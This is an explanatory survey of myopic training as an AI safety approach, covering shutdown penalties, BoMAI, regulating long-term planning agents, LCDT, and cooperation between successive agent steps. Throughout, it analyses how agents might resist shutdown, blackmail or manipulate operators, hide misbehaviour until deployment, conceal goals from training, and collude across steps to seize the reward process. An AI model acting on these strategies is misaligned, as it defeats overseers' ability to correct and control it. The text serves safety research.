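The timer works because time passes whatever the robot does. A stop button is harder to get right, because an agent that gets more reward when nobody presses it has a reason to prevent the press, and an agent that gets more when somebody does has a reason to cause it. The robot has no such reason to interfere with its clock, since a wrong clock could make it miss the deadline and incur the penalty. But the timer gives people no way to correct the robot before the deadline. If someone tried to switch it off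 after three minutes, it would still resist, because it would lose seven minutes of reward.

Another design in Holtman's paper has a stop button and an automatic stop after a set number of steps, but the agent plans with a model in which neither has any effect, so it gains nothing directly by disabling them. Holtman points out that an indirect incentive can remain. An agent that wants paperclips might find that it can get more paperclips by threatening people, and that the threats work better if it blocks the button first. Adding a short horizon would remove that incentive only if the threats took longer than the horizon to produce paperclips.

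The proof also assumes that some policy shuts the agent down with certainty, but real switches can fail. If the most reliable policy succeeds with probability q, the same steps give a guarantee of q − 1/C. Suppose the robot's switch fails once in a thousand times. With C = 100, the robot loses 1 point on average to that risk, so it would give up at most about a minute of folding to remove it. With C = 1,000,000, the penalty is ten million points and the average loss is 10,000. The robot would then abandon the laundry and spend its ten minutes making its shutdown more certain, perhaps by building a second machine to guard it. A larger C therefore tightens the guarantee but also gives the robot more reason to take drastic precautions.

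### Ten minutes of laundry

Suppose it would take the laundry robot at least a day to take over the world. If it counts only ten minutes of folding, it gains nothing by trying. But it still has a reason to protect those ten minutes. If it could make itself safe from interruption in two minutes, it would give up a fifth of its reward to do so if it saw more than a 20% chance that someone would otherwise switch it off at the start, or more than a 40% chance that this would happen halfway through. A robot that counted ten years of folding would give up a day to remove a risk of about 0.03% that someone would switch it off at the start.

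The cutoff makes self-protection less attractive, but the agent may still seek power it can gain before the cutoff. Ten minutes may be enough time for a software agent that can copy itself to another machine in seconds. The designer can respond by running the agent in short shifts, with a person deciding after each one whether to start another. This works only if the agent doesn't count rewards from the next shift, because otherwise it has a reason to influence that person's decision.

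Trade can lead an agent to serve goals that lie beyond its cutoff. Another agent that cares about the far future might offer to fold half the shirts now if the robot installs a program on its owner's network. The robot would get its reward within ten minutes and wouldn't care what the program did next year. Even without a far-sighted agent, many short-sighted agents with overlapping horizons could pass such favours along and together build up power that none of them wanted for its own sake.

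Once the robot has the folded shirts, it has no reason to keep a promise, so a sensible buyer would insist on delivery first. This limits what the robot can sell, but it can still sell passwords, access to a building and copies of its own software, all of which it can hand over in minutes. A cutoff doesn't protect against such deals, so the designer has to restrict whom the agent can deal with and what it can give away.

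Imitation poses a similar problem. If the reward measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches a person's, the agent will do what a person would do, which may include saving money, making allies and guarding against dismissal. A person does these things for their later benefits, but the agent gets its reward for each one immediately, so even T = 1 would not discourage them. The designer would have to choose examples in which people don't behave that way, or accept that the agent will sometimes act like someone with long-term plans.

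The robot may also doubt its clock. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the clock runs fast. When the clock shows that ten minutes have passed, the robot can still affect its rewards only in the 1% of cases where some time remains. It will keep working for those rewards because it loses nothing by doing so. The shutdown penalty reverses this, since continuing to run now carries a 99% chance of a heavy loss, and a cautious robot would switch off a little early. A designer could also tell the agent to use as little energy as possible whenever its options are otherwise equal. That helps when the task is certainly finished, but if there is even a tiny chance of more reward, the options are no longer equal and the agent keeps working.

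**Successors** need not share the robot's cutoff. A helper that folds for ten minutes and stops is worth as much to the robot as one that folds for ten minutes and then spends years acquiring more laundry. If the second kind is easier to build, the robot will build that. It has no reason to want a lasting successor, and building one takes time away from folding, so this may rarely happen with physical machines. It may happen more often with software, which is easier to copy. The designer can waive the penalty only if the agent's creations are also off, but must then define what counts as a creation, and the agent may look for things that fall just outside the definition.

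### Damage after the cutoff

An agent can also cause later harm that does nothing to increase its reward. Suppose an agent designs a tower and gets its reward when the inspectors approve the finished building. A cheaper steel would pass inspection but fail after five years. If the cheaper steel raises the reward at all, the agent will choose it, even if it knows the tower will collapse. A longer horizon would help if the reward function counted the collapse as a loss.

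One reply is to use approval reward, with the inspectors scoring the design by how long they expect the tower to stand. But if the agent understands steel better than the inspectors do, it may find a defect they can't detect, and it has an incentive to use that defect if it saves money.

Shortening the horizon therefore makes an agent worse if its goals match ours well, because it will use up resources for quick returns and leave problems for later. But it makes a badly matched agent easier to control, once the horizon is too short for the agent to do much damage on purpose. How short that is depends on the agent's abilities, and even a few seconds might be too long for a very capable system. A system with a horizon of a few seconds would also have no reason of its own to care whether a building was still standing next year.

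### An agent in a sealed room

In the examples so far, it is a matter of chance whether gaining power takes too long. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a setup designed so that an agent can gain power over the outside world only when it is too late to be of use to it. The agent, BoMAI (short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions to maximise the reward for the current episode only.

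When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of zero for any remaining steps. The agent can affect the outside world only if the operator walks out, and by then every reward it is maximizing is already fixed. This depends only on the order of events, so it holds however fast or clever the agent is and however many minutes the episode lasts. It also doesn't require the agent to be ignorant of the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later treatment of the same design, notes that an advanced enough agent would infer that the outside world exists.

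But the operator is also in the room, so the agent can gain by flattering, misleading or pressuring them. The agent also has a reason to keep the door closed until the episode ends, because opening it early reduces its reward. The design confines the usual incentives to the room, but the operator still has to resist the agent's manipulation.

#### What the agent believes about its reward

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in the simple version of the argument. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, including what determines its reward. The reward could be the number the operator enters or whatever number is in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit everything BoMAI has seen. If it came to believe the second, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that later tampered with the memory.

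The proposed solution is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, a model that needs three more cells than another starts with a millionth of the other's weight, other things being equal. In the harmless explanation, nothing outside the room can affect the current rewards, so the model can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. A model in which outside events change those rewards has to track those events too, so it should need more memory.

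Cohen and colleagues assume that this always holds for models that predict accurately enough. They prove that the probability that the agent keeps using harmful models forever approaches zero as β does. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes. The evidence for the memory assumption is modest. Among the better performers on a public leaderboard for game-playing and control programs, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

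Both results describe what happens eventually, so they guarantee nothing about a particular early episode. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. BoMAI is also impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. It is useful as a proof that a general, reward-maximising agent need not seek unlimited power.

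#### What leaves the room with the operator

The agent gains from an answer that convinces the operator, whether or not the answer is right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer and come back better prepared. They could, for example, spend the next episode asking for the best argument against a new proposal. That seems reasonable for a mathematical proof, which people can check before they use it. If the answer is a design for a drug or a tower, people may discover the fault only through the harm it does, and the agent has no reason to prevent that harm.

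They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is convincing if the operator recognises the danger. An operator who leaves with instructions that look helpful might cause the damage unknowingly, although the agent would have no incentive to arrange this for its own sake.

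### Rules for agents that plan far ahead

A long horizon can give an agent reasons to deceive people that a short one would remove. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call for rules on AI systems that nobody can test safely. They are mainly concerned with "long-term planning agents", whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

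The case for a ban rests on a problem with testing. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers have to give it an opportunity, or something it mistakes for one. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that a real opportunity is dangerous, and that an agent that recognises a fake one may behave well until the test is over. This is a long-term plan, since the agent gives up something during the test to gain more afterwards. An agent whose goal stopped before the end of the test would have no such reason to hide how it would otherwise behave.

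A regulator would still have to decide which agents the ban covers. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, observes that the only specific criterion in the *Science* article is the amount of computation used in training. Osogami considers this a poor guide for agents that do much of their reasoning after training, when they search through possible plans. An agent can also store the results of that reasoning and reuse them later, so measuring the computation behind each decision wouldn't be enough either.

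Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human supervision. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T actions. Developers would have to list the actions available to the agent, state the limit and supply evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that reached the limit could consult a person and continue under supervision. The count could leave out steps with no outside effect, such as producing a single word while reasoning.

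A limit on actions is easier to check than a limit on goals, because an overseer can count an agent's actions but can't see how far ahead its goals extend. But an agent with long-term goals and only T actions could still use the last one to start a long-lasting process, such as a program that nobody will think to stop. Osogami suggests also building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down.

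Even then, good behaviour at one limit is weak evidence of good behaviour at the next, as the worker's sudden switch from building to tampering showed. Osogami acknowledges that longer sequences make more dangerous outcomes possible, and presents the proposal as a starting point to be used alongside other rules.

Several agents working together are harder to regulate, because each can stay within its own limit while their combined actions go far beyond it. Osogami proposes counting all their actions as one connected whole. A central controller could do this, or the agents could do it themselves if they reported their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance, without communicating.

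## How a one-step agent can still act for later steps

Osogami has no solution for cooperation without communication, which can also arise within a single system. An agent that counts one reward at a time is in effect a series of agents, one per step, none of which has a stake in how the next one fares. These agents may still cooperate, depending on how each reasons about the others and whether it knows which of them it is, even though we would expect each to take what it can get now and ignore its successors.

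### The button problem

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) explores this with a button that an agent can press once per episode. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Not pressing it gives 0. Unlike textbook episodes, these deliberately affect one another, to expose agents that act for the sake of later episodes.

The goal is an agent that always presses, even though pressing lowers the total reward across the series. This is because refraining stands in for deception, which also gives up reward now for more reward later.

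An agent can lose reward because its predecessor pressed a button. This matters even to an agent that counts only its own reward, which would otherwise seem certain to press its own button because the resulting loss falls on someone else.

| | Agent presses | Agent refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor refrained | 1 | 0 |
| Predecessor pressed | −9 | −10 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both rows. But if every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9, whereas they all get 0 if every agent refrains.

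### Correlated choices

The agent's predecessor was probably running the same program and facing the same choice, so it probably reasoned the same way. If the agent refrains, it can be fairly confident its predecessor did too. It then expects 0 instead of −9, even though the two don't communicate. This style of argument is called superrationality.

Whether the argument works depends on the agent's decision theory, which is its rule for turning beliefs and goals into a choice. *Causal decision theory* favours the action with the best effects. *Evidential decision theory* favours the action that would be the best news, so it also counts what the action reveals about things the agent can't affect. *Functional decision theory*, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies of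 the agent.

A causal reasoner presses, because its predecessor has already acted and pressing adds 1 whatever the predecessor did. Evidential and functional reasoners refrain if the two choices are closely enough linked. For the evidential reasoner, let a be the chance that the predecessor pressed, given that the agent presses, and b the same chance given that the agent refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10a and refraining is worth −10b. Refraining is therefore better whenever a − b is more than 0.1, so a fairly weak correlation is enough. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, for example, pressing is worth −5 and refraining is worth −4.

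The first agent has no predecessor and gains nothing by refraining. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) makes this point with a stamp-collecting AI that cares only about today's stamps but works for tomorrow's, because it assumes yesterday's collector did the same. The first collector might still do this, because it can't be sure it is the first. In the button problem, if choices are perfectly correlated, a 10% chance of having a predecessor is enough to make the agent indifferent.

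Some current language models reason like this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Eight of the nine defected essentially every time in the plain game. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

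The models' written reasoning suggests a selfish motive, since it mostly appealed to their own payoff and rarely to the common good. Superrational arguments became more common as the stated similarity rose. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally and defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, which fits neither theory well.

The experiment used only ten samples per decision, and some models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, so their cooperation didn't always come from careful inference. The experiment still shows that a system can cooperate for selfish reasons when it believes the other player thinks as it does. Kundu and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic that more capable models tend to express more favourable attitudes toward evidential decision theory. If that carries over to behaviour, a cutoff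 could become less reliable as models improve.

Training may push the other way. As *Non-myopia stories* explains, a process that reinforces only immediate reward works against any habit of giving reward up, however clever the reasoning behind it. That pressure disappears once training ends, and it reverses if the habit happens to earn more reward in training, for instance by making the system look well behaved. (A simple learner can also come to cooperate with its own past choices without any such reasoning.)

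For the button example to apply to real deception, the agent must also have some reward to hope for. Xu and Hubinger suggest that this might be continued existence, or a small chance of deployment, which would bring a very large reward, though they admit that this is ambiguous. An agent that wants only a high score on its present task has less to gain from its predecessors' restraint.

### Not knowing which step it is

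Now change the button so that each press takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, including the one that pressed if it is among them. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses and gets 1. If it doesn't know which step it is at, and gives probability q to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 10) = 1 − 10q

Refraining is therefore better when q is above 10%. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at any of 1,100 steps, q is about 9%, so it presses. With 1,200 steps, q is about 17%, so it refrains.

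A causal reasoner can accept this argument too, because pressing could itself lower the agent's own reward. If the penalty fell only on later agents, the causal reasoner would still press.

Xu and Hubinger give a second example, in which Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. But there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions before assigning payoffs, so if only one defects, each expects 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. Cooperating gives 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector, so two selfish players both cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating is better against either move whenever the chance of a swap exceeds one third.

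For an AI system, the important uncertainty is whether it is in training or deployment. A system that can't tell may behave in training as it would in deployment, or the reverse, depending on which has more at stake. Telling it the truth would remove the uncertainty only if it believed what it was told, and developers who run realistic tests have reason to keep it uncertain.

### Two buttons and a predecessor who predicts

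Suppose an agent has two buttons. STOP gives the agent +1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and gives +10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that finds itself running might take its existence as given and press STOP.

But the agent's predecessor may have decided whether to let it exist by predicting what it would do. A predecessor that wants the 10 points would allow only a successor that defers. If the predecessor predicts by simulating its successor, the agent can't be sure that it isn't in that simulation now, with its existence not yet decided. The predecessor may not need a simulation, since it could reason about what its successor will do.

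Xu and Hubinger call this a counterfactual mugging, after a thought experiment about a coin toss. A reliable predictor asks you for money because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have given you far more, but only if it expected you to pay on tails.

The numbers support the argument less well here than in the other cases. An agent that defers gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would presumably get by never existing. The argument works only if the agent values existence for its own sake or expects its successor to defer too, which would raise its total to −1 + 10 = 9.

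Agents that follow functional decision theory accept arguments of this kind. So do agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation. Causal and evidential reasoners press STOP if they are sure they are real and have no successor to rely on, because deferring would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good. A deployed system that did accept the argument might serve the aims of earlier versions of itself, especially if it could serve them a little while giving up almost nothing.

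### Paying back earlier actions

The same problem arises in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), which describes a possible language model that cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its present action. Such a model could hardly seize power with one action, so a takeover would need many actions to work together, each chosen for its own reinforcement.

Suppose an agent's early actions help it gain control of the reward system at a later step. At that later step, the agent can reward any earlier step it chooses, but it has no selfish reason to reward the ones that helped. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay on reaching town, but a selfish traveller has no reason to pay once there. If the agent predicts at an early step that helping won't be rewarded, it won't help.

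In theory, reinforcement learning selects for causal reasoners, which wouldn't reward earlier actions for helping with a takeover that had already happened. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because a system that controlled its own rewards would give up almost nothing by rewarding those actions. It would be enough for the system to care slightly about other actions, or to have a habit of honouring deals that require little of it. Free riding is another obstacle to collusion. If every action gets the maximum reward after a takeover, the agent at each step would prefer to leave the risk of getting caught to the other steps.

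### A deliberately dumb decision theory

Most of these problems arise because the agent is, in a sense, too clever. Xu and Hubinger therefore suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent that used it would follow five rules:

- It defects against copies of itself.
- It cheats on deals that rest only on agents' reasoning about one another, and it can't bind itself in advance.
- It never doubts which agent it is.
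- It refuses counterfactual muggings.
- It never changes itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never builds one.

A causal reasoner follows the rules about copies, deals and muggings, and might follow the one about doubt. It breaks the rule about self-modification because causal reasoners do worse than functional ones on many problems, so one that expects such problems has reason to rewrite itself.

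This objection is weaker when T = 1. In the original button problem, the predecessor has already acted, so the agent can't get a better reward by rewriting itself now. It would need someone to inspect its new program and reward it for what they found before the step ended. Such opportunities are much easier to find with a longer horizon.

Another objection, from a reader of the proposal, was that an agent can be certain of who it is and still be wrong, for instance if it is certain that it lives in a simulation. The designer would have to give the agent a specific, correct belief about its origins, and nobody can yet shape an AI's beliefs that precisely. Xu and Hubinger had suggested that an agent might avoid doubts about who it is by planning with only its most probable model of the world, as BoMAI does, but that fails if the agent lives in a simulation according to that model. The reader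 expected that making an agent reliably dumb in this way would be about as hard as aligning it.

### Ignoring effects that run through other agents

Shimi and Hubinger proposed a more concrete approach in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. The agent starts with a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, with some points marked as agents' decisions. It traces every path from its present choice to another agent's decision or a later decision of its own, and cuts the last link before that decision. It then assumes that other agents will respond to a fixed guess about its behaviour, whatever it actually does, and picks the action with the best effects in the altered graph. It cuts the links only when it decides, so it can still learn how its actions affect people.

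In one test, an agent passes through training stages, where an overseer watches, and then deployment stages, where nobody does. The agent can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment gives 4. Cooperating gives no reward and moves the agent to the next stage.

With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p expects a payoff of p + (1 − p) × 4p, which is highest at p = 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger's figure of one third fits an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An ordinary causal reasoner therefore sometimes behaves well in front of the overseer in the hope of defecting later. The LCDT agent thinks nothing it does can influence the overseer, so it considers only the deployment payoff and always defects. The designer wants this because the bad behaviour then shows up in training, where people can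 correct it.

This agent has no reason to modify itself, since it can't see how the change would affect its later decisions. It has no reason to preserve itself either. One commenter noted that it might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will act the same way regardless. Hubinger replied that this was acceptable, since the agent would do it in training too and the designers could fix it. LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training, and designers must make it behave well by other means.

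That job may be hard. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in asking a person to open a door, and if its reward comes from a person's judgement, every action looks equally good to it. It also ignores any harm that reaches people through their own decisions, so it would accept a great deal of it for a tiny gain elsewhere. Shimi and Hubinger expect LCDT to be most useful for agents that imitate something trustworthy, such as an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves. Such an agent only has to match a prediction, which it can do without influencing anyone.

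The altered graph can also contradict itself. If the agent burns someone's kite, it knows that the kite is gone but must still expect the owner to steer it left or right as before. Holtman, whose own designs also plan in deliberately unrealistic worlds, pictured the owner miming with an invisible kite. The calculation still produces an answer, though perhaps a useless or dangerous one. Hubinger accepted the contradiction, arguing that it affects only the agent's decisions, not what it learns.

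**Recognising agents** is another weak point. If the agent represents a person as a mass of neurons, none of which counts as an agent, it cuts no links and is free to deceive them. Someone could also run 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and use a simple program to reward them for a particular action. The program isn't an agent, so LCDT doesn't cut the link to the reward, and an agent that couldn't tell whether it was one of the copies would have good reason to take that action. Likewise, in the button problem with the penalty after step 1,000, the penalty reaches the agent through the button rather than through anyone's decision, so LCDT cuts nothing and the agent refrains, as an ordinary causal reasoner would.

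An LCDT agent could start building a paperclip factory that takes years to finish, as long as it expects its later selves to carry on and no one else's decision lies in between. One commenter thought it misleading to call this myopia at all, and considered Shimi's alternatives, "selective myopia" and "agent myopia", only a little better. The objection seems right, because LCDT limits which effects the agent considers but not how far off they can be. A designer who also wanted a time cutoff would have to add one.

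### Harmful goals that fit in one step

Even an agent that resisted all these arguments could be unsafe, because its goal for the present step might be bad. An agent that wants human approval now has a reason to alter the brain chemistry of the person who gives the approval. Xu and Hubinger discuss having the overseer judge each action from a state of mind that the action hasn't affected, but an overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it. If an AI plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI, an overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it, and one who doesn't read it can't judge its effects as well. An overseer who rejects whatever they can't judge would limit the agent to actions with immediate benefits that are easy to explain.

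An agent could also have the one-step goal "do not press the button". It would refrain every time without looking ahead, and its behavior would match that of an agent sacrificing reward for its successors. Any sequence of actions fits some one-step goal, because we can give each action in the sequence a reward of 1 at the step where it occurs and every alternative 0. Xu and Hubinger think training is unlikely to produce goals this contrived, but they conclude that knowing an agent is myopic is never enough to guarantee that it is safe.

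## Whether short-horizon training produces a short-sighted agent

We specified the short horizons of the agents in the examples so far. With a trained neural network, developers choose only the rewards and the training method. *Myopic training* reinforces an action only for its immediate or near-term reward. A *short-sighted agent* has goals that stop at a near cutoff. The safety arguments depend on the agent being short-sighted, but developers can directly carry out only myopic training.

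A goal that extends beyond the episode can earn just as much reward as one that ends with it, as in the earlier example of the can-collecting robot. Suppose developers score the robot each evening by that day's cans, but it wants to collect as many as possible over the next century. It scores lower only if it gives up cans today to collect more later, for example by spending the afternoon exploring a new floor. Training then weakens whatever led it to explore. If the robot never gets such an opportunity, or doesn't take it, training doesn't penalize the longer-term goal.

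Myopic training therefore never rewards the robot for caring about tomorrow, but it penalises the robot only when that care lowers today's score.

### A game against one's past self

Even the claim that myopic training never rewards far-sighted behaviour needs checking, because a training method can reward it by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests for this. In one of them, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

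| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating reduces the learner's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, while always defecting averages −1/2. But defecting always gives more immediate reward, so a learner with γ = 0 should defect. The researchers want it to defect because cooperation stands in for something like a news site's algorithm changing its readers today so that they are easier to predict tomorrow.

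The learner can't see its last action, and its whole policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Trained on only the immediate reward, it almost never learned to cooperate.

The table shows why. While the probability of defecting stays fixed, the learner's present action is independent of its last one. The bonus for having cooperated last time is therefore equally likely whether the learner now defects or cooperates. On average it adds the same amount to the reward for either action, so defecting still earns 1/2 more.

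Adding population-based training changed the result. In this method, which developers use to tune the settings of a training run, many learners train side by side. At fixed intervals, the procedure overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The rewards were unchanged, and each learner still had γ = 0. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

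A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier. Ordinary training kept the guess near zero, while population-based training could push it above 0.5.

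### How the cooperation got in

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations, and they tested each with an algorithm that could cooperate only for that reason.

If population-based training compares learners every ten steps, a steady cooperator has already benefited from its earlier cooperation by the time of the comparison. It gets 0 on the last step and a steady defector gets −1/2, so the procedure copies the cooperator. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

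Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when its horizon was no longer than the learners'. A learner's policy hardly changes between steps, so a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and that earlier cooperation tends to raise its current score.

In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, five agents always cooperate, and after every step a procedure copies the best agent over the worst. Suppose one agent begins to defect. It gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so the procedure copies it over a second agent. On the next step, the new defector gets 1/2, but the original gets −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. One step later, both defectors get −1/2 and the three cooperators still get 0, so cooperators begin to replace the defectors.

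Q-learning can show the same effect without any population. In this version, the learner keeps a running average of the reward it got right after each action, picks the action with the higher average, and acts at random a tenth of the time. If its last action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would defect. But its actions come in runs. If its present action matches its last one with probability m, the averages are

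cooperating: m − 1  defecting: 1/2 − m

and cooperating looks better whenever m is above 3/4. The learner behaves like an evidential reasoner in the button problem, although it has no beliefs about its past self.

In three of the first five runs, the Q-learner settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time, with both averages close to −0.07. It did so in ten of all 30 runs. The cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, compared with the usual 3,000.

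However, the agent always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it an invented memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and began the game as if it had just cooperated. The experiment shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it isn't evidence that Q-learners often end up cooperating.

### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, takes the benefit of an investment away from the learner that made it. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment, and all of them move to the next copy after every step. Cooperating then improves the score of the next learner to arrive, which is a disadvantage because population-based training ranks learners against one another.

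Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learner came to cooperate most of the time.

It failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts what each visitor will click and chooses the article at the top of the page. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and readers become more interested in topics they see there. The network can therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by changing who reads the site and what they like.

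With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests moved further from where they began. Some change was unavoidable in the simulation, and in most runs only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. Comparing networks of equal accuracy is more informative. The networks from population-based training had changed their readers more than the others had when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the opportunity to change their readers.

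Context swapping didn't noticeably slow these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to this problem because the audiences in different copies drift apart, so a network that moves between them keeps meeting readers who need different predictions. The overall pattern also depended on their settings, and held when the initial audience was roughly evenly mixed and readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

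### Which stretch of time training makes a model care about

Developers can call any convenient unit an episode, but that doesn't determine how far ahead training pushes a model to look. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, separates the two ideas. The *intuitive episode* is a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the action's results. Nothing that happens after training ends can affect an update to the model, so if training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months and may be much shorter.

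In the prisoner's dilemma with population-based training, the intuitive episode is one step, but the incentivized episode is longer. Language models are another example, because training pushes them to do some computation that helps with later words as well as the next one. A developer who treated each word as an episode would therefore underestimate the length of the incentivized episode. Researchers also apply selection when they try several training methods and keep the best, though Carlsmith expects this to be weak compared with the direct updates.

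Carlsmith and *Non-myopia stories* both rely on Krueger and colleagues' results and cite no replication. The experimental evidence that training can reward behaviour beyond the intended episode therefore comes from very small learners, and large models might be either more or less prone to such behaviour.

A goal can also extend beyond the incentivized episode. For example, a model rewarded after ten minutes for the gold coins it has collected could learn to want coins for all time. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for a few billion years and so can't have selected people for their effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people care about those effects. The comparison shows that such goals are possible, but not how often training will produce them.

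The definition is harder to apply when the longer goal earns *more* reward within the episode, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more of the model's capacity for finding coins. Carlsmith still calls this a beyond-episode goal, because the updates don't depend on what happens after the ten minutes. One commenter objected that this makes pressure towards longer goals impossible by definition, when we can say at most that it may be rare. The objection matters in practice because a developer who has measured the incentivized episode correctly still can't conclude that a longer goal would give the model no advantage.

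### Where longer goals could come from

*Non-myopia stories* describes several ways a model could come to care about more than its current episode. Its example is a stamp collector that is rewarded each evening for that day's stamps.

**Imitation** is the most direct way that even a greedy agent can come to act on long-term plans. If someone asks a language model to run a business as a well-known entrepreneur would, it may take on the entrepreneur's ambitions for the next decade. Further training may discourage this, but users still find prompts that make models drop their trained restrictions to stay in character.

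**Simplicity** may also favour long-term goals. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is simpler than "collect as many stamps as possible before 11:59 tonight", so if training tends to find simple goals, it may leave out the deadline. This is a reason to expect no time limit, but it gives little reason to expect one length of limit over another. As Carlsmith remarks, it isn't clear that five minutes is a simpler limit than a month.

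Short-horizon training could also strengthen a long-term goal by rewarding **concealment**. Suppose the collector wants only blue stamps, and passes up others that would have counted towards its reward. If it comes to care about blue stamps in future years, and understands that training can change its goals, it has a reason to collect every colour for now so that training leaves its preference intact. Collecting every colour raises its reward, so training could strengthen the long-term goal without correcting the preference for blue. The argument requires a model that understands its own training well. It also assumes that training could less easily remove the preference for blue than make the goal long-term.

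A reader of *Non-myopia stories* doubted that such training would produce a stamp maximiser at all. It might instead produce a collection of habits that had led to stamps in the past. A habit has no planning horizon, but it can still have long-term effects. If opening accounts with dealers once helped the system get stamps within a day, it may keep opening them long after this stops helping.

Developers who want a model to handle month-long projects may train it on month-long episodes. Carlsmith points out that a month is still far shorter than a trillion years, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about the distant future. But the model gets practice in predicting and weighing delayed results, a skill it could then use to pursue a longer-term goal. And a model that wants only its reward for the month would already have a reason to help seize control of the reward process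 if doing so could increase that reward within the month.

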